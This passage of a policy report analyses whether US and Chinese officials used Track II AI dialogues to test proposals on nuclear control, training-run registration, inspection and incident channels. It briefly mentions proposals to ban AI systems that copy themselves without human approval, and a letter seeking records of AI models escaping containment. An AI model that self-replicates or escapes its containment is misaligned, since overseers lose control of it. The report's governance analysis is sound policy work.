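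Forrest gave some of the credit to the dialogue's glossary of AI terms. The two teams published it in August 2024, months into the official negotiations. The first six entries they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The teams set out definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to agree on shared ones. It could help an interpreter or a negotiator avoid mistakes, but it was not a source of new language for the presidents.

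The claim about wording is therefore equivalent to grade 4. The only evidence is the order of events, and the American government's text came before anything the dialogue published on the subject.

### Did officials use it as a test?

No official or participant has said that anyone was asked to raise the nuclear principle. Shanahan describes quiet dialogue on the topic, which could equally have been a trial balloon or experts pursuing a subject that worried them. Sarah Beran, by contrast, said that officials had floated ideas about military talks.

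The timing also makes a deniable test unlikely. By February 2023 the State Department was publicly promoting the principle and circulating it to other governments under its own name, so officials had no need to hide their interest in it. A test of the principle itself would have made most sense before 2022. The dialogue was running then, and Schneider's nuclear scenarios may date from those years, but the dialogue's published conclusions from that period concern other weapons.

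After that, Washington could still have used unofficial talks to explore narrower questions, such as whether Beijing would sign a statement with the United States alone, or whether dropping the words about "informing" a decision would help. This is the most plausible version of the trial-balloon theory and resembles Beran's case, but nobody has reported that it happened.

China is even less likely to have been testing American opinion. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published its policies on military AI and was still waiting for comparable documents from China. Beijing could learn the American position from those policies without having to ask.

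Officials might also have learned little from Chinese experts' agreement. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons. If so, the experts would have agreed whatever their government intended. Suppose they had a 98% chance of agreeing if Beijing was willing to sign a statement and a 90% chance if it was not. Their agreement would raise an American official's estimate of Beijing's willingness from 50% to only 52%.

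Beijing's behaviour in 2024 fits this. An American who took the experts' agreement in April as a sign of government policy would have been wrong in September, when China stayed out of the Seoul declaration, and right in November. China may have had other reasons for staying out. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China often resists texts about "responsible" military technology because it considers the word politically charged. Washington needed to know whether China would accept the principle in a particular setting, and the experts' agreement did not show that.

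When reporters in Lima asked how China's position had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for its decision-making. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). A secret test of the proposal in Track II meetings could explain the change, but so could ordinary bargaining, or a Chinese decision that a small concession to a president with two months left in office would do no harm.

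The nuclear principle gets grade 4 as a trial balloon. The consultations with the Pentagon before and after the Thailand meeting do not raise it to grade 3, because they concerned standards for testing military AI, and DefenseScoop does not report that the nuclear principle came up. If Shanahan or a former official said the consultations also covered nuclear launch decisions, the grade should improve. This could happen soon, since most of the people involved are alive and giving interviews.

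### Why it is a poor guide to inspection

The Lima statement required neither country to give up anything it was known to want. CNAS observed in 2022 that nuclear command systems in both countries still relied on human decisions. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control to AI, and defended the statement as a place to start. China did make a diplomatic concession, if Sullivan is right that Beijing had to distance itself from Moscow. But the Chinese military did not have to switch off any system or explain one to the United States.

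Neither government can check whether the other is complying. The sentence is not legally binding and does not define "control". An AI system could analyse radar data, conclude that an attack is under way and recommend a launch to a leader who has six minutes to respond. A human would make the decision, so both governments could say that they were keeping to the principle, even if the leader had no practical way to question the recommendation. CNAS suggested in 2026 that experts from the two governments still needed to work out what implementing the agreement would mean.

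Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications would be unrealistic, and wants both countries to consider the benefits of using it there. He also cites the difficulty of verification as an obstacle to going further. Sullivan says verification is hard for AI in general, because inspectors can count missiles and warheads but would find it much harder to count algorithms or find out everything a given algorithm can do.

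An agreement to admit inspectors to data centres would lack nearly all the features that made the Lima statement possible. It would have to specify who could enter, what they could examine and what would happen if they found a violation. It would also be much riskier to propose. American officials could ask for the nuclear principle in public, be refused for more than a year and lose very little. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would test the idea of inspection deniably, because they had so little to hide when they asked China for a single sentence.

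## Training-run registration and international inspection: is there an official behind the proposals?

Scientists from China and the West have publicly asked governments to register large AI training runs since at least March 2024, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Nobody has produced evidence that an American or Chinese official asked them to. By late 2026, politicians in Washington and London were proposing controls on AI under their own names, but apparently no serving official in Washington or Beijing has suggested letting the other country see a register of training runs or send inspectors.

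### What the scientists asked for

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants called for "coordinated global action" on AI safety research and governance. IDAIS has met four times since, and each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

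IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting that March, calls on governments to "immediately implement domestic registration for AI models and training runs" above certain thresholds. It also calls for an "international audit" to decide whether each country's rules meet global standards, with access to world markets depending on the result. The auditors would check a country's regulations, but the text does not give them access to data centres.

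The Venice meeting in September 2024 came closer to proposing inspection. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories proposed an international body to make sure states adopted "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". They hoped states would eventually be able to check one another's "declarations of significant training runs" using independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips, and they asked for research money to develop these methods.

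In Shanghai in July 2025 the participants asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning limits that AI must never cross, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

In London in April 2026, the signatories asked for much less. Tsinghua University's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news item about the meeting, includes the full English text. The signatories wanted the leading AI countries to build "domestic capacity to evaluate" whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also wanted legally binding rules on pre-release testing and arrangements for sharing threat information across borders. They did not ask for training-run registration or international inspection. They may have dropped these because the new threat seemed urgent, as they expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities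 within a year.

### Who signed, who paid and who listened

Some signatories work for companies that would have to register. The founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

A few signatories worked for governments. The head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute signed in Beijing and Venice, and a senior official from Singapore's technology and media regulator also signed in Venice. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. This suggests only that the ministry tolerated the statement. The lists for the first four meetings include no serving American official.

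The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has hosted the recent meetings. Its partners were the Berggruen Institute for the Venice meeting, a state-backed laboratory and a research institute for Shanghai, and an Oxford University programme for London, according to IDAIS and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Silicon UK, a technology news site, reported that an organisation in Berkeley, California, supports the series. This is presumably FAR.AI, which has a page about the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and whose founder signed the first four statements. The organisers' account names no donors, so it does not rule out government money.

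In Beijing, the scientists agreed on the text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The organisers write that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". In Venice, policymakers joined the scientists on the second day to discuss how countries might work together on the proposals. The scientists met senior Chinese officials again in Shanghai. The organisers do not name any of these officials or describe any meeting with American officials.

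The officials' enthusiasm in Beijing is weak evidence that they support registration. The same statement also included proposals to ban AI systems that copy themselves without human approval and to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety. An official could welcome some of this and have no interest in registration. The officials promised nothing, and the only account of their reaction comes from the organisers, who have reason to report a warm one.

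### Did an official prompt the statements?

There is no sign that anyone in Washington asked the scientists to raise registration at the Beijing meeting, or that they reported back afterwards. The meeting would still have suited an American official who wanted to try out the idea. Private citizens put it directly to senior Chinese officials, so nobody had to guess whether Chinese professors were reflecting their government's views.

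American officials also had little need to hide an interest in domestic registration. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs had been public for over four months by the time of the Beijing meeting, so Chinese officials could already read it and respond.

A Chinese trial balloon is harder to rule out, because people at state institutes helped to host the meetings and signed the statements. But the evidence on China's AI safety policy suggests that scientists were trying to persuade officials. Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. A Carnegie Endowment study of the origins of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, attributes its creation to years of "strategic positioning" by policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until officials adopt it. A published statement is also a poor way to test an idea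 discreetly, and the Venice statement was republished in full as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting.

The IDAIS proposals for registration and verification get no grade as trial balloons. The scientists briefed officials afterwards, but there is no account of them consulting officials beforehand, so the evidence doesn't support grade 3. It doesn't support grade 4 either, because American policy on domestic registration came before the Beijing statement, and no government has adopted the international version.

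In April 2026 the signatories of the London statement urged states to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". This sequence does not show that the scientists supplied the idea, and a shared trigger is a simpler explanation. On 7 April, ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this announcement the turning point for official talks, and it probably also influenced the scientists.

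### Closed talks in 2023 and 2026

The Financial Times reported that governments knew about the 2023 Geneva talks between AI companies and Chinese experts, but that is weak evidence of official backing, as the Lavrov meeting showed. No participant seems to have said publicly that an official gave them a question to ask, or that registration came up, so the talks get no grade. Company staff understand training runs better than most diplomats, but they would have been awkward messengers because a Chinese listener would have struggled to tell whether they spoke for Washington, their employer or themselves.

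Public accounts of the meetings in the summer of 2026 are no more specific. Samm Sacks told NPR that the ones she attended were "very substantive" and that she heard a sense of "shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan, the retired general, had noticed Chinese participants becoming more willing to talk even though they felt that China was behind. Neither described a particular proposal or an official who wanted a reaction to one, so these meetings get no grade either. Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a high level that they needed to work together on safety, which suggests she didn't think officials were already using the meetings to prepare proposals.

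MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank recently made a more intrusive request, for access to Mythos, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Access would have let Chinese experts study what the model could do, as an inspector might want to. If officials in Beijing were behind the request, they learned the company's answer at little risk and could deny having asked. But the think tank may only have wanted to find flaws in Chinese software before attackers did. Nothing public connects an official to the request, and this report does not grade it.

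### The channel for AI incidents

The idea of a US–China channel for AI incidents appeared in unofficial proposals before it appeared in official policy, and may have passed from one to the other. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS signatories called for an international body and for "incident reporting". After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the think-tank researchers Karson and Koh published a detailed design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They suggested that the two governments warn each other quickly if, for example, an AI system malfunctioned dangerously or thieves stole a powerful model.

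They thought the existing lines were unsuitable. The one between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the people answering would lack technical knowledge. They proposed a channel between civilian agencies. The State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, might handle the American end. The Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, might handle the Chinese end. Officials would keep the line working by using it for routine exchanges between emergencies.

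Karson and Koh also kept the proposal undemanding. Participation would be voluntary, and messages would cover technical facts, not intelligence or accusations of responsibility. Neither country would have to report its training runs or let anyone verify what it said.

In September the governments agreed to create such a channel. The only evidence that unofficial proposals contributed is that they came first, so this is a grade 4 case. Karson and Koh wrote that they were publishing early to "surface this idea" and get comments from researchers. They did not mention a request from an official. The two governments had already announced an AI dialogue by then, so Karson and Koh were partly responding to that announcement. The idea of a crisis line is also decades old, so negotiators had little need for a think tank to suggest it.

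American officials soon made their interest public, announcing plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The officials may already have had a private assurance from Beijing. If so, they probably got it through official contacts, since the two sides held their first AI talks under the trade mechanism around the same time.

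The details that Karson and Koh worked out have not visibly carried over to the planned US-China AI incident channel. Bessent described the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

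Other scientists have openly asked for something stricter. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October with 420 signatories, asks for an international body to record cases in which AI models escape the systems meant to contain them. Companies would have to report these cases, and the reports would eventually become public. The proposal would force companies to reveal failures that the government channel lets them keep private.

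### The companies' appeal of September 2026

In the month the governments agreed on the channel, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow development of the most advanced models. NPR reported that the call "did not go over well in China".

The proposal came from the companies with the most to gain from keeping their lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argued that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The timing was also bad, because in the preceding weeks the Trump administration had accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property from American models and had threatened sanctions. Beijing had accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI.

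This looks like reactive devaluation, which means discounting an idea because a rival proposed it. Chinese leaders did not dismiss the danger itself. In July, Xi had spoken of the need to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for international limits on AI. In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), the technology investor Kevin Xu saw "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety.

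But China had a good reason to dislike the idea whoever suggested it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models were 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores earlier in the year and about 3% behind by October. A country catching up this quickly would give up a lot by slowing down. Nobody put the same proposal to Chinese officials under a neutral name, so it is impossible to tell how much their reaction depended on the proposal itself and how much on who made it.

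The companies were probably not acting for the White House. Later that month Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. American officials still saw how China responded to a slowdown proposal, without having to make one themselves. Asking privately at a Track II meeting might have produced a more considered answer, since nobody in Beijing would have had to respond to a public demand from American companies.

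### What governments can now propose

The trial-balloon theory assumes that some ideas are too politically risky for governments to propose. By late 2026, this was plainly no longer true of US controls on American companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of which had become law. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow CAISI to make companies limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. Such limits would be much more intrusive than a duty to report a training run.

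Two Democrats and a Republican announced the SAFE AI Act under their own names in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House had meanwhile given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China's Cyberspace Administration also oversees security assessments of models before release, as Karson and Koh note.

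Legislators can propose things that a president would rather not, and the White House can truthfully say that a bill is not its policy. A bill therefore offers some of the deniability that people look for in Track II meetings. Officials could watch how Beijing responded to a bill that offered mutual inspections. But Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision in any of the three proposals, and the American public would see a bill at the same time as the Chinese government.

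Leaders also propose general principles freely. In September Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told the UN that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and his plans include independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Liam Byrne, a member of parliament who questioned him that day, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that many of the principles had been in a public parliamentary report two weeks earlier.

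Britain intends to pursue the idea when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. A public proposal from a friendly government can be an alternative to Track II, because the United States can wait for China's reply before taking a position. However, "independent checks" could mean that each country appoints its own auditors, with no foreign inspectors.

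Beijing has made its own proposals. Xi called in July for "a consensus-based global governance framework", and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding signatories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that no major Western democracy signed, and describes WAICO as an initiative on infrastructure and capacity aimed at the Global South, which does not sound like the start of an international inspection body.

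| Measure | Official support in Washington | Official support in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Government checks on the country's own AI companies | Three proposals in Congress and a White House deadline for hiring auditors | Security assessments already required before release |
| Human control as a general principle | Agreed for nuclear weapons in 2024 | Agreed for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Xi has called for it more broadly |
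| Voluntary warnings about AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Showing the other country a register of training runs | None known | None known |
| Admitting the other country's inspectors, or international ones | None known | None known |

Ideas similar to training-run registration and international inspection have public advocates outside government. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants AI safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on America's. Kimmel describes a published scenario called Plan A, in which countries agree to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029, but he calls it "wide-eyed". Officials might still need a closed meeting to find out what response such proposals would get.

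### Why the record is thin

Secrecy and recency certainly explain some of the gap. Sarah Beran's account of floating ideas about military talks came about three years later, and those ideas were harmless. An official who floated the idea of foreign inspection in 2025 would have much more to lose by talking about it now. The lack of such accounts therefore can't settle whether an official was behind the proposals, and evidence about what officials wanted is a better guide.

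The ideas may also be too immature to test. American companies have had no federal duty to report their training runs since Trump revoked Biden's order, so the US government has no register to share. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for another 18 months. The IDAIS scientists themselves thought that verification needed more research. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, citing a lack of data and different views of the risks.

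This explanation is incomplete, because governments that want an agreement will bargain over inspection methods that do not yet work well. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators argued for weeks about the number of nuclear test inspections, although nobody had tried the inspection methods in a field exercise. If officials wanted an agreement on AI, they could already ask unofficially whether the other side would accept inspectors in principle, and leave the technical questions for later.

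The remaining possibility is that officials have not been interested, and in Washington the evidence for this is fairly good. Trump's speech to the UN was hostile to international restraint. Two months earlier, the United States had sent only working-level officials to a UN dialogue on AI, where its representative talked mostly about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the consultations before that meeting, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Experts at a Track II meeting may therefore be keen to discuss inspections that neither government has on its agenda.

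Beijing's view is less clear. Xi speaks more warmly about global governance than Trump does, but the organisation he founded does not carry out inspections. Chinese officials who share the suspicion of containment that Kimmel describes would have no reason to float the idea themselves, though they might listen to find out what the Americans would accept.

A low chance of success makes a deniable test less attractive as well. Take the earlier worked example with 80% accuracy and the same costs of 10 for a rejection and 1 for leaks, but suppose officials see only a 5% chance that Beijing would accept inspectors. If *V* is the value of an agreement, the test is worth running only if:

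0.05 × 0.8 × *V* − 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 > 0

This means *V* has to be more than 72.5, compared with 20 in the original example. Someone who thinks inspections could prevent a global catastrophe might easily put the value that high, but a government that regards AI mainly as an economic race would not.

Officials could become more interested as domestic controls develop. Once the US government has its own evaluators inside AI companies, it will be able to offer China similar access in exchange for access there, and will have some idea of what it would be giving away. But in September 2026, Kimmel's advice to both governments on preparing for their dialogue was still to ask AI safety experts for help, explain what officials needed to know and "get closer to the margins of the Track II AI dialogues". He would not have needed to give this advice if officials were already using those dialogues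 to try out their own ideas.
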